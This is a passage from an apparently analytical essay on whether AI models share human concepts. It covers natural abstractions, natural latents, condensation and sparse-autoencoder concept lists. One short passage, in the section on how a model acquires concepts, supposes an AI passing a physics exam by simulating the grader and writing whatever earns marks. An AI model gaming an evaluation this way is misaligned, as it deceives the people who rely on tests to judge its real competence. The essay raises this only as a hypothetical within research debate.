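Wentworth doesn't claim that every human concept is natural. He suggests that the sign of an unnatural concept is that people get confused whenever they try to discuss it, because no two of them mean quite the same thing by it. He doesn't count the old classification of whales as fish as an example, since whales lie at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. It still helps to think of a whale as a fish when studying its body shape, and as a mammal when studying its metabolism or genetics. This is close to Dupré's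 view, except that Wentworth expects there to be only a limited set of classifications in the world.

*An Ontology of Representations* argues that even the concept of temperature depends on choices that physics doesn't determine. Entropy, for instance, measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given overall state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells before counting them, and classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells.

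The choice of cell size doesn't affect temperature, which depends only on how entropy changes with energy. For a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy. The choice of which large-scale quantities to track is harder to dismiss, since observers with different instruments might track different ones.

*An Ontology of Representations* also notes that a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature, although no single microscopic property underlies both. This is less of a problem for Wentworth, who asks only for a useful summary. If anything, a summary that works for such different systems seems more natural.

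### Two goals on one grid

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when learners agree on a concept, it is almost entirely because they are similar to one another. It lists four ways in which they have to be similar.

To form the same concepts, learners need similar senses, since one with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". They need similar environments, since someone who has never met modern technology won't have the concept "laptop". They need similar constraints, since a tarantula won't form the concept "Bulgaria" however much it is exposed to Bulgarian history. They also need similar goals. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that signals nectar 40 metres away, which people understood only after years of studying bees.

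These examples mix several differences together, so the post uses an imaginary game to isolate constraints and goals. The game is played on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player scores one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half.

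A program could play the game perfectly with a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. If training penalises long programs, it may instead produce a much shorter one that plays equally well using one rule for "top half" and another for "bottom half". Only the shorter program uses the concepts of a top half and a bottom half.

A second player has the same grid, the same view of it and the same pressure to keep its program short, but a different goal. It scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. The post predicts that this player will form the concepts "inner square" and "outer rim", and will not need concepts for the two halves. This is plausible, but nobody trained these players to test it.

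The game also shows what a difference in goals can do to coverage.

| Part of the grid | Pixels | First player wants | Second player wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, inner square | 8 | black | black |
| Top half, outer rim | 10 | black | white |
| Bottom half, inner square | 8 | white | black |
| Bottom half, outer rim | 10 | white | white |

Suppose a person means "top half" and has to choose from the second player's concepts. "Inner square" and "outer rim" are each wrong on 18 of the 36 pixels. Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" adds only "every pixel" and "no pixel", which are also wrong on 18, so none of the available concepts does better than random guessing.

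A list taken from the long program would have perfect coverage, since joining 18 of its single-pixel entries with "or" gives exactly "top half". But 36 pixels allow $2^{36}$ such combinations, about 69 billion, and picking one takes 36 answers, so the person would have to label every pixel.

One commenter replied that the two players would learn each other's concepts if they played on the same board. The first player would need "inner square" and "outer rim" to predict which pixels the second was about to flip. Wentworth had similarly agreed, in the discussion of his own post, that influential agents can make an otherwise unnatural concept natural by using it. The concept of money, for example, is useful even to a learner who doesn't want money, because other agents use it.

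The same reasoning applies to models that learn from human writing. Such a model is trained largely to predict what people will write next, so it benefits from having the concepts they use, whether or not it shares their goals. It can learn that some gardeners dislike poppies without disliking poppies itself, provided its training data includes enough writing by such gardeners. If a preference is rare, representing it may not improve the model's predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses.

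### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth agreed in the post's comments that learners need mostly the same environment to converge, but he thought they don't need similar senses. He added that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter mentioned Tadoma, a method deafblind people use to follow speech by touch.

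He flatly disagreed about goals and constraints. He argued that learners that differ in both should still converge, provided that their circumstances reward general-purpose abilities and the learners acquire them. He added that a failure to converge across such differences is one of the main things that would falsify his hypothesis.

He reasons that a learner could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this might take exponentially more computation. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. He therefore expects reasoning that is both efficient and correct to use natural abstractions. A narrow or weak learner will use only some of them, and two such learners are more likely to use the same ones if they have similar senses and goals.

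On this version of the hypothesis, the pixel game is not a counterexample, because its players need only one narrow skill. But the condition about general ability could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. If every learner with strange concepts is judged not yet capable enough, no learner can be an exception. A fair test needs a separate measure of capability, such as performance on tasks unlike those in training. Because of the condition, the hypothesis also predicts little about small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which researchers have used for much of the work on listing concepts.

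Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but no natural concept is only slightly different from "tree". Goals influence which concepts a learner takes from the set, but they don't change what is in it. If this is true, a person only has to point roughly at a concept to identify it, which would explain why so few examples are enough. A model's nearest match to a natural concept would also be the concept itself.

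A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected with an analogy to data compression. The best way to compress a file depends on what the user cares about only when the file has to be so small that some information is lost. Concepts may likewise depend on what someone cares about whenever the full summary is too large for a learner to handle.

Another commenter gave an example from botany, where about eight traits of plant species, including height, seed size and leaf thickness, compress into two dimensions that account for roughly 80 per cent of the variation. It isn't clear why anyone should stop at two, since a timber grower and a seed seller might well keep different parts of the remaining variation.

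Wentworth compares concepts to clusters of points on a graph. Different algorithms draw slightly different boundaries, but they find six clusters, or three, or two, and no number in between. He therefore accepts small differences between learners, and these often don't prevent coverage. Differences become a problem when one learner finds six clusters and another finds two, or when most of the new cases lie near a boundary.

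*Abstractions are not Natural* discusses a compromise that Alex Altair suggested. Small changes in a learner's goals might change its concepts only slightly, so two learners would need vastly different goals to end up with very different concepts. This would give the phrase "a wide variety of learners" a precise meaning, but it requires a way to measure the distance between two goals and between two sets of concepts. The post called the idea promising but did not identify any work on it.

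### Sharks, dolphins and squid

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) defends a more modest position, with a biological comparison from an earlier post by Jan Kulveit. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors, but they have nearly the same shape because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look completely different. Convergence can therefore be real and still depend on something the animals happen to have in common.

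According to the post, the same should be true of concepts. Learners should converge when they have similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have only a limited number of good solutions available. Some pressures are nearly universal. Computation always uses resources, so every learner gains from compressing what it knows. Describing an apple atom by atom would take around $10^{25}$ variables, but its position and momentum are often enough.

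How much learners must have in common to share a concept depends on the concept. According to the post, aliens who live under the same physics should discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they also live at a similar scale, where a metre and a second are ordinary amounts, they should have concepts like containers, tools and obstacles. They would also arrive at apples, chairs, money and promises, according to the post, if they studied Earth or learned from human data. This puts "apple" and "money" in the same group, although one is a fruit and the other a social convention.

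The post argues that convergence explains most of the evidence for natural abstractions as well as naturalness does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) describes new findings that language models learn representations so similar that a simple rotation and scaling can relate one network's to another's. But language models learn mostly from human writing, so their representations might be similar because of the writing or because of the world it describes. Training on more kinds of data wouldn't fully settle which explanation is right. As *An Ontology of Representations* points out, even a collection of every existing dataset would contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments they designed.

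Several readers found the distinction between natural and convergent abstractions unclear. One commented that the evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are part of the same phenomenon, since wings would not have evolved repeatedly without those laws. By the same reasoning, if very different learners keep arriving at a concept, something in the world must make that concept useful to them.

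The difference seems to be one of degree. Another commenter proposed that natural abstractions come from the pressures nearly every learner faces to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. If learners must have more than this in common before they agree, the claim is weaker and less interesting. An experiment could measure the degree by keeping the environment fixed and varying the learners' senses, goals and architecture. The more of these changes a concept persists through, the stronger the case that it is natural. Agreement on ordinary examples may not be enough to show that a concept is shared, since image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples but can be fooled by changes that people barely notice.

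A third commenter argued that natural abstractions require an objectively correct way to measure similarity. Two colours can be close when we describe them by their red, green and blue components but far apart when we use hue, saturation and lightness. If no description is privileged, learners may agree only because they happen to use the same one. Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue" raises the same problem.

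One reply was that information theory avoids the problem, because the amount of information one thing carries about another stays the same if we reversibly relabel the states of either. This removes the dependence on how we describe each thing, but someone still has to decide where one thing ends and the other begins, and a different division could produce different summaries.

### What coverage needs

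Coverage needs only the weakest of the three claims. If a model has learned to tell the gardener's weeds from her poppies, and the list captures that distinction, it doesn't matter to her whether other learners would learn it too.

A model won't necessarily learn a natural concept. Temperature may be natural, but a model trained only on photographs can't tell which of two identical-looking gas cylinders is hotter.

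The stronger claims, that a concept is convergent or natural, give a reason to expect a shared concept before anyone has checked for it. A merely shared concept may disappear when the developer retrains the model. A convergent one should reappear as long as the data, tasks and constraints stay similar, and a natural one should survive larger changes, provided the new model is capable enough.

One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "unique abstraction hypothesis", on which people and AI systems end up with the same abstractions, from a "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which the world allows many good summaries. Rival schools of thought in science seemed to the commenter to count against the unique version. The commenter was optimistic even without it, because an AI system might list enough useful abstractions to include the human ones while keeping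 the list short enough to search.

Whether that works depends on how many useful abstractions there are. In the pixel game, four concepts are enough for two players. But each new goal could add another pair, and there are about 34 billion ways to divide the grid in two.

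## When one learner's concept can be translated into another's

In the pixel game, neither player could build the other's concept from the items on its own list. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out. It considers two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different concepts to make them. Alice wants to be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. She doesn't know which concepts Bob uses, so the guarantee has to hold for any he might use. If Alice is a person and Bob is a pretrained model, she is asking when the model must contain the information her concept needs.

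### Mediation and redundancy

Both learners observe two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the detailed states of the air in two corners of a room. They agree on the probability of every combination of observations. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that neither of them observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell require each learner's latent, $\Lambda$, to account for everything the two observations have in common:

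$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

They call this condition mediation. Their standard example is a die with an unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones, but only because they reveal something about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous ones.

The other condition, redundancy, requires that each observation alone determine the latent, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals its colour. Usually a little uncertainty remains, which the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ measures in bits. This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers someone who has seen $X_i$ would still need to identify $\Lambda$. A latent is approximately redundant if this entropy is at most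 some small $\varepsilon$ for each observation.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation, which requires it to contain everything the observations share, and redundancy, which excludes anything else. Alice could satisfy mediation alone by remembering every detail of $X_1$, or redundancy alone by remembering nothing.

Temperature comes close to this in a gas at equilibrium. Even a small region of the gas holds enough molecules for a precise estimate of the temperature, and every region gives nearly the same estimate. Collisions scramble the other details, so once someone knows the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one corner don't help to predict those in another.

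### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose that $\Lambda$ mediates between the observations and that $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Once we fix the value of $\Lambda$, the observations are independent, so anything we compute from $X_1$ is independent of anything we compute from $X_2$. But we can compute $\Lambda'$ from either one and get the same answer. Two quantities that always match can be independent only if neither varies, so $\Lambda'$ has just one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

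The argument survives small errors. If the conditions hold only approximately,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The first term on the right is the information the observations still share given $\Lambda$, and it is zero if mediation is exact. The other two terms are the redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the sizes involved with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (here, the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches give the same one unless the coin is almost fair. About 6 per cent of the possible coins are close enough to fair to leave real doubt about the median, up to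 one bit each. The exact average is 0.058 bits.

The first batch determines its own median perfectly, so its error is zero and only the second batch's error counts. Someone who knows the bias can therefore be uncertain about the median by at most 0.058 bits. Counting the error for both batches would give a looser bound of about 0.12 bits.

Coverage is about mistakes, so we need to convert bits into an error rate. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, leaves open whether low conditional entropy means that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does for latents with discrete values. If we always guess the most likely value, a standard inequality shows that the share of wrong guesses is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. At 0.058 bits, less than 3 per cent of guesses are wrong.

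The main theorem is that if Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction follows immediately, because her natural latent is redundant and his latent is a mediator.

The "only if" half relies on Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could use $X_1$ itself, which mediates trivially because someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. If Alice's guarantee holds in both cases, each observation alone must determine her latent, which is the definition of redundancy.

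The "if" half works even if Alice's own latent doesn't mediate. "Warmer than 20 degrees" doesn't mediate between two corners of a room, because both corners also reveal how much warmer it is. But it is nearly redundant, so any mediator Bob uses will nearly determine it. The same is true of an odd concept like "between 15 and 17 degrees or above 30". The guarantee covers natural latents and anything we can calculate from them, so a person's concept can be much cruder or stranger than the natural latent behind it.

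### Two bits that usually agree

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time, and Alice uses $X_1$ as her latent. It mediates but isn't redundant. If Bob uses $X_2$, his latent leaves

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47$$

bits of hers undetermined. His best guess is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, twice the share of mistakes that the gardener with the poppies would accept.

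Alice can't solve this by choosing a better latent. All four combinations of the bits occur, so the only latent that each bit determines with certainty on its own is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits usually agree.

Information theorists studied the two halves of this problem in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much information can be determined exactly from either of two variables alone, and Aaron Wyner asked how little information a mediator between them can contain. For these bits, the first amount is zero, the second is about 0.87 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three amounts are equal.

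### What the guarantee is worth

Alice's guarantee concerns every partner she might have, so even if it fails, she may still agree perfectly with her actual partner. In the example of the two bits, Bob might happen to use $X_1$ as well. The conditions for a natural latent are therefore necessary for a guarantee over all possible partners, but not for coverage by one actual model, which someone can test directly. This difference matters for the argument that coverage requires convergence, because that argument uses the theorem as a premise.

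The guarantee can also hold when Bob has no useful concepts. Suppose $X_1$ is a photograph and his latent is the entire photograph. Any concept someone could apply by looking at the photograph is then a function of his latent, but it was already a function of the raw pixels. In terms of the conditions for coverage, the theorem can show that a model encodes a concept, but not that any method will extract it as an item on a list.

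Translation is easier if Bob's latent is natural too, because each latent then determines the other. If each has ten possible values, the translation is a table with ten rows, and ten well-chosen examples can fill it in.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a learner that has to predict some observations from others with limited memory. It is also the largest redundant latent, so it suits a learner that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible intuitions about learning, but neither is a theorem.

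### Where natural latents are missing

Two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ have an exact natural latent if and only if there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ always holds and the observations are independent given that shared value. Few things in the world meet this condition exactly, so the interesting cases are nearly always approximate.

Whether even an approximate natural latent exists can depend on how you divide up the observations. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so the bias isn't redundant across single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell suggest dividing 1,000 rolls into two halves, since each half gives roughly the same estimate of the bias.

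Even so, the coin example fits the conditions only loosely. A second batch of flips as long as the first doubles the evidence about the coin's bias, which adds about half a bit of information however long the batches are. Two batches of 1,000 flips share only about four bits, so half a bit is a noticeable error. Carol's median has a much smaller redundancy error, but it doesn't mediate between the batches, because two batches that both have a majority of heads still tend to have similar numbers of heads.

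The half-bit figure uses a looser definition, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic. Neither observation has to determine the latent, but once someone knows one observation, the other must add almost nothing about the latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) announced a proof that wherever a latent approximately meets the looser definition, some latent meets the stricter one with a comparable error. One step turned out to be invalid and was hard to fix, but a note on the post reports a new proof a year later. If the new proof holds, researchers can search for latents that meet the looser definition, knowing that some latent also meets the stricter one with a comparable error.

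The theory is harder to apply to everyday concepts. One commenter asked Wentworth how it could apply to "dog", since any atom in a dog could just as well belong to a cat or an elephant. Wentworth agreed that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. A weaker version requires only that we can recover the latent when any one part is missing, but he thought this was too weak, because we can still recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing.

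Wentworth would like a condition in between, perhaps that most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms are enough. The obvious way of writing this down fails because information can be spread across a set of variables so that all of it can be recovered from any 2 per cent of them but none from a single one. He hoped that limiting how much information each variable can hold would rule this out.

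Dividing the data into larger parts sometimes helps. One dog may have three legs, but any thousand dogs chosen at random will show that dogs usually have four. The general properties of dogs are therefore an approximate natural latent over large groups of dogs. This is somewhat reassuring about models trained on millions of photographs, but it concerns what dogs are like in general, and someone choosing a concept from a list wants to know whether the animal in one photograph is a dog.

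### Learners that almost agree

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, which a person and a neural network never will. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee nearly identical natural latents.

A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart in $D_{\text{KL}}$, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions and the one used in training DivDis. That is how much evidence it would take to convince one of them of the other's view, yet Alice's natural latent consists of a million bits and Bob's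 is empty.

The counterexample rules out any general guarantee based on that measure of distance, but it may not matter much in practice. Alice and Bob disagree completely about how the channel works, and 50 bits seems small only compared with a million. One commenter doubted that a person's experience and a language model's training data differ in this way. Another pointed out that a sensible learner with two rival theories of the channel would keep separate concepts for each, instead of looking for one latent that fits the mixture.

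The post also describes a partial repair, which constructs a latent by resampling each observation, meaning drawing a new value for it based on the others. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but the learners now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. A later addition to the post proves a bound of this kind for any two distributions, though the bound gets weaker as the number of observations grows.

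The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so they can disagree about everything else. Abram Demski makes the same point in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), using shared observations such as the readings of scientific instruments. A person and a model could meet this requirement for photographs of plants while disagreeing about politics.

### Variables, distances and codes

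In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner raised several technical objections to Wentworth's earlier results, including that the choice of variables can create or destroy redundancy. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of a central point, so the position of either reveals which side both are on. But one could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. These two numbers are independent in the example, so the redundancy disappears.

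Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which gives learners a strong reason to divide the world into small patches of space and time and not to mix distant patches. Chan, Lang and Jenner weren't convinced, because the centre of mass combines all the particles in a system and is still a reasonable quantity to use. A physicist added that research on quantum measurement has the same problem and also relies on locality to solve it.

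Dividing observations into local patches works well for gases and gears, but it is less clear what would count as a local patch for a language model, whose observations are pieces of text. Two learners that divide text differently might each have natural latents, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that one learner's latents can be translated into the other's.

Another objection was that some results, such as the telephone theorem, hold only at infinite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has wiped out that information in another galaxy. Most concepts people care about are useful only over limited distances, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would miss them. The telephone theorem also doesn't limit how large the surviving summary can be. Wentworth agreed that he needed finite results, and later said they had been harder to get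 than he expected. The 2025 theorem largely meets this objection, since it applies to two observations at any distance and specifies how much error to expect.

The objection about encoding is the most serious one for coverage. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, but doesn't measure how hard that information is to extract. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the extreme case of an easily computed cryptographic function whose output contains all the information in its input, even though recovering the input is practically impossible. Wentworth accepted this objection completely and said he had made it his main area of work. The 2025 theorem still has the same gap, because Bob's latent may determine Alice's through a function so complicated that no probe or sparse autoencoder would ever find it.

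### Condensation

A single natural latent also can't represent concepts at several levels. Two firs have more in common than a fir and an acacia do. Any variable we could recover from every tree would leave out what only firs share, so two firs would still be correlated even if we knew that variable. A mixed forest therefore has no natural latent, although "tree" and "fir" are both useful concepts.

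Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows many latents, each attached to a set of observations. Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk where clerks keep notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks never carry more text than the answers require. Information relevant to several questions should go in a notebook of its own, with a tag for each question.

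In symbols, let $Y_S$ be the latent attached to the set of observations $S$. To answer a question about a set $A$, a learner reads every latent whose set overlaps $A$, at a cost of

$$\sum_{S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H(Y_S \mid \text{latents attached to larger sets containing } S).$$

This is at least $H(X_A)$, the entropy of the observations in $A$. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every $A$.

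*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". A learner that stores each word separately uses two bits per word, so it reads four bits to recover two words. That is one bit more than their joint entropy of three, because the topic is stored with each word. If the learner instead stores the topic once, tagged for all three words, and adds one bit for each word, the number of bits it reads for any set of the words equals their joint entropy.

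Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree, in the sense that each latent in one, together with those attached to larger sets, determines its counterpart in the other. Gillen and Chiang show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) that the corresponding result for two natural latents is a special case. They also show how to build a condensation from a natural latent, and how to build a natural latent from a condensation when the observations have almost no structure at lower levels.

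Condensation therefore applies to more kinds of concept, but it still has the earlier limits. According to Demski, some sets of observations have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and the theory leaves out how much computation a clerk needs to get the answers from the notebooks. It also assumes that both learners share the same division into observations. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and is himself more interested in what learners happen to have in common, though the mathematics so far resembles Wentworth's in picking out one correct set of latents.

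*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes this by describing "almost perfect" condensations, whose latents match one to one if each is attached to a clearly different set of observations. Without that separation, each latent of one learner depends on a small number of the other's. Suppose two learners summarise a long random walk by its position at different checkpoints. Their latents won't match, but we can estimate one learner's positions from a few of the other's. This would still be useful for coverage, as long as the list's rules allow combining a few items. Eisenstat says he can prove theorems of this kind but lacks realistic examples to which they apply.

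Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the theory to real models, scoring features from a small transformer and GPT-2 by the resources needed to answer questions with them. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, on the opening words of children's stories. It did worse when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because it used a separate feature for each word and could keep only a few of them. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately. Kirchner thinks this may be because the experiment divided the text by word position, which means little in a random passage.

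These results show that the score can rank methods of listing concepts. Kirchner hasn't yet tested the agreement theorem itself, but suggests doing so by training two autoencoders from different seeds and checking whether the lists that score well contain the same concepts.

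## The argument that convergence is required

The translation theorem guarantees that a model contains the information for a concept only if the concept is a natural latent or something we can calculate from one. A more general argument reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. It is a reconstruction, because its parts come from different people, and some of them would reject the whole:

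1. Selection can return only a concept that the list contains or that its rules can build.
2. A model acquires a concept because the concept helps with the training task, or else by accident.
3. If neither the world nor the task forces a concept on learners, nothing assures us in advance that this model has it.
4. People want to rely on the list without checking it for each concept.

The conclusion is that people have good reason to rely on the list only for convergent concepts.

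Benoit and colleagues state the point about selection explicitly, and for that reason they call listing the most critical stage. Both sides of the dispute about naturalness accept the claim about how models acquire concepts. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that networks form concepts such as "tree" because a good summary lets them predict without passing around huge amounts of detail. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that mice have a concept for the vibrations of an approaching cat because it helps them avoid being eaten.

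Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, comes closest to claiming that nothing guarantees a match between human concepts and an AI system's. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) quotes his view that an AI system's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. Wentworth gives this only about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right, but he accepts that if human concepts have no faithful translation into the system's own, even an instruction to do what we mean will fail, because the system has nothing that matches our words.

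People want to rely on a list of concepts without checking it because of how they use such lists. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders to researchers who don't yet know which concept they need, so these researchers can't test beforehand whether the list includes it.

### How a model comes to have a concept

The claim about selection is true of any fixed list, almost by definition, but people can change the list or do without one. On judgements of harmlessness, fine-tuning a model directly did much better than reweighting HyRe's 100 heads, though fine-tuning may have needed far more labels.

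The claim about acquisition doesn't account for concepts that a model can build from others. No model gains anything by learning "grue", but a model that has "green", "blue" and dates has all the parts needed to build it. The gardener's concept may be built the same way. If "self-sown" and "poppy" are each useful for predicting what people write or photograph, combining the model's concepts with "and" and "not" can produce hers, even though that concept never helped with training.

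A concept can also be useful to people studying a model even if it doesn't appear in the model in any convenient form. *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it marks where a tree begins and ends. In the comments on the 2024 post, Wentworth played devil's advocate by describing an AI system that represents the whole world as quantum fields. A commenter thought such a system would still need human concepts to pass a physics exam. Wentworth answered that it could instead simulate the grader and write whatever would earn the marks.

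No real system has enough computing power to do this, so the claim about acquisition is reasonable for the models people use. It is less secure for systems with vastly more.

### Offside and other things people write about

The main objection is that a model trained on human writing learns far more concepts than the structure of the physical world requires. A civilisation on another planet would not invent football's offside rule, but a model predicting the next word of a match report will make fewer mistakes if it can tell who was offside. Units of measurement are another example. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre isn't, since other cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia. Any model trained on enough text will learn all four units.

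A rough calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose a concept matters for a share $f$ of the words in the training text, and having it saves the model an average of $b$ bits of prediction error each time. Learning it then lowers the average error by

$$\Delta = f \cdot b \ \text{bits per word}.$$

If knowing the offside rule saves a model one bit on one word in a million, it saves ten million bits over ten trillion words of training text, so training strongly favors learning the rule.

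Lists extracted from language models do contain concepts of this kind. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for popular tourist attractions, and for sarcasm. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

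A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post turned the point into an argument against extreme pessimism. A system that couldn't grasp human concepts at all would learn nothing from our physics books, and would have to rediscover science by slow experiment. If it can learn our science from our books, it can probably learn what we want from them too. The last step is not well supported, because physics books describe electrons in much more detail than anyone has described what a particular gardener wants. But the argument makes it hard to believe that translation would fail completely for a model that learned from human writing.

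Wentworth grants that people can make a concept natural for other learners by using it widely. "Offside" also fits the earlier definition of a convergent abstraction, because models trained on similar text will agree on it. So the objection succeeds only if "convergent" means that any capable learner of the same world would find the concept, whatever data it had. If agreement among models trained on human writing is enough, the argument still holds, and people can rely on many more concepts.

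### What the data leave out

We can rely on human writing to convey a concept only as far as people have written about it. In 1990, football's offside rule changed so that an attacker level with the second-last defender was no longer offside. A model trained only on older match reports would have learned the old rule perfectly but would get these cases wrong today, because it couldn't have learned from its data how the rule would change.

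The problem with personal variants of a concept is instead that they are rare. If the gardener's tolerance of poppies affects only ten words in the training set, learning it saves about ten bits, a millionth of what learning "offside" saves, so it is hardly worth the capacity.

Commenters on Wentworth's post argued at length about how a model would extend a concept to cases that nobody has judged. One commenter imagined training the quantum-field system to predict a philosopher's moral judgements. While the philosopher is there to answer, training corrects every mistake. But the system may be predicting sound waves in one part of the room, or the memory of a computer that stores the philosopher's books. Once the philosopher has gone, those predictions are no longer related to moral philosophy.

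Another commenter, who approached the problem as a machine-learning engineer, replied that developers test models on held-out data (examples kept back from training) and fix the ones that generalise badly. This commenter also expected a model trained on so much English to form concepts close to an English speaker's. The first commenter answered that held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences.

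The answer about held-out data applies to ordinary models as well as to the far-fetched quantum-field system. The chest drains pose the same problem, since held-out X-rays from the same hospital would also show them. The engineer's second point is better. A bias towards English speakers' concepts would help with new cases if English speakers extend the concept in the same way as the person who labelled the data.

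In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky gave a more detailed view than the line Wentworth had quoted. He would not be surprised if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts related to possible actions, and least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a category that a system may lack if it never experiences effort.

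Wentworth replied a year and a half later, in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any system that has to predict people, although he wasn't confident. But he expected the system to use the concept only to describe our thinking, whereas we use it to manage our thinking.

This difference matters a great deal if the question is what an AI system will care about, but less if the question is coverage. A person who wants to sort textbook chapters into easy and hard needs only an entry on the list that sorts them correctly, and a concept the model uses to predict readers would be enough.

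### Checking the list

The argument also assumes that people must either check each concept or rely on convergence. But they could test a list on a sample of known concepts, much as a factory tests a sample of its light bulbs. If a share $p$ of the concepts people might intend are missing from the list, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen concepts all turn out to be covered is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

For 500 concepts, this chance drops below 5 per cent once $p$ is above about 0.6 per cent. A list that passed all 500 tests would therefore deserve a good deal of trust, even without an explanation of why the model learned those concepts.

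Tests on this scale exist, but their results are discouraging. Peng and colleagues describe one in which researchers generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can also test only concepts that they can name and label, and for those they hardly need a list. The concepts that people can't name in advance may be rarer or stranger than the tested ones, in which case the sample is not random and the calculation doesn't apply to them.

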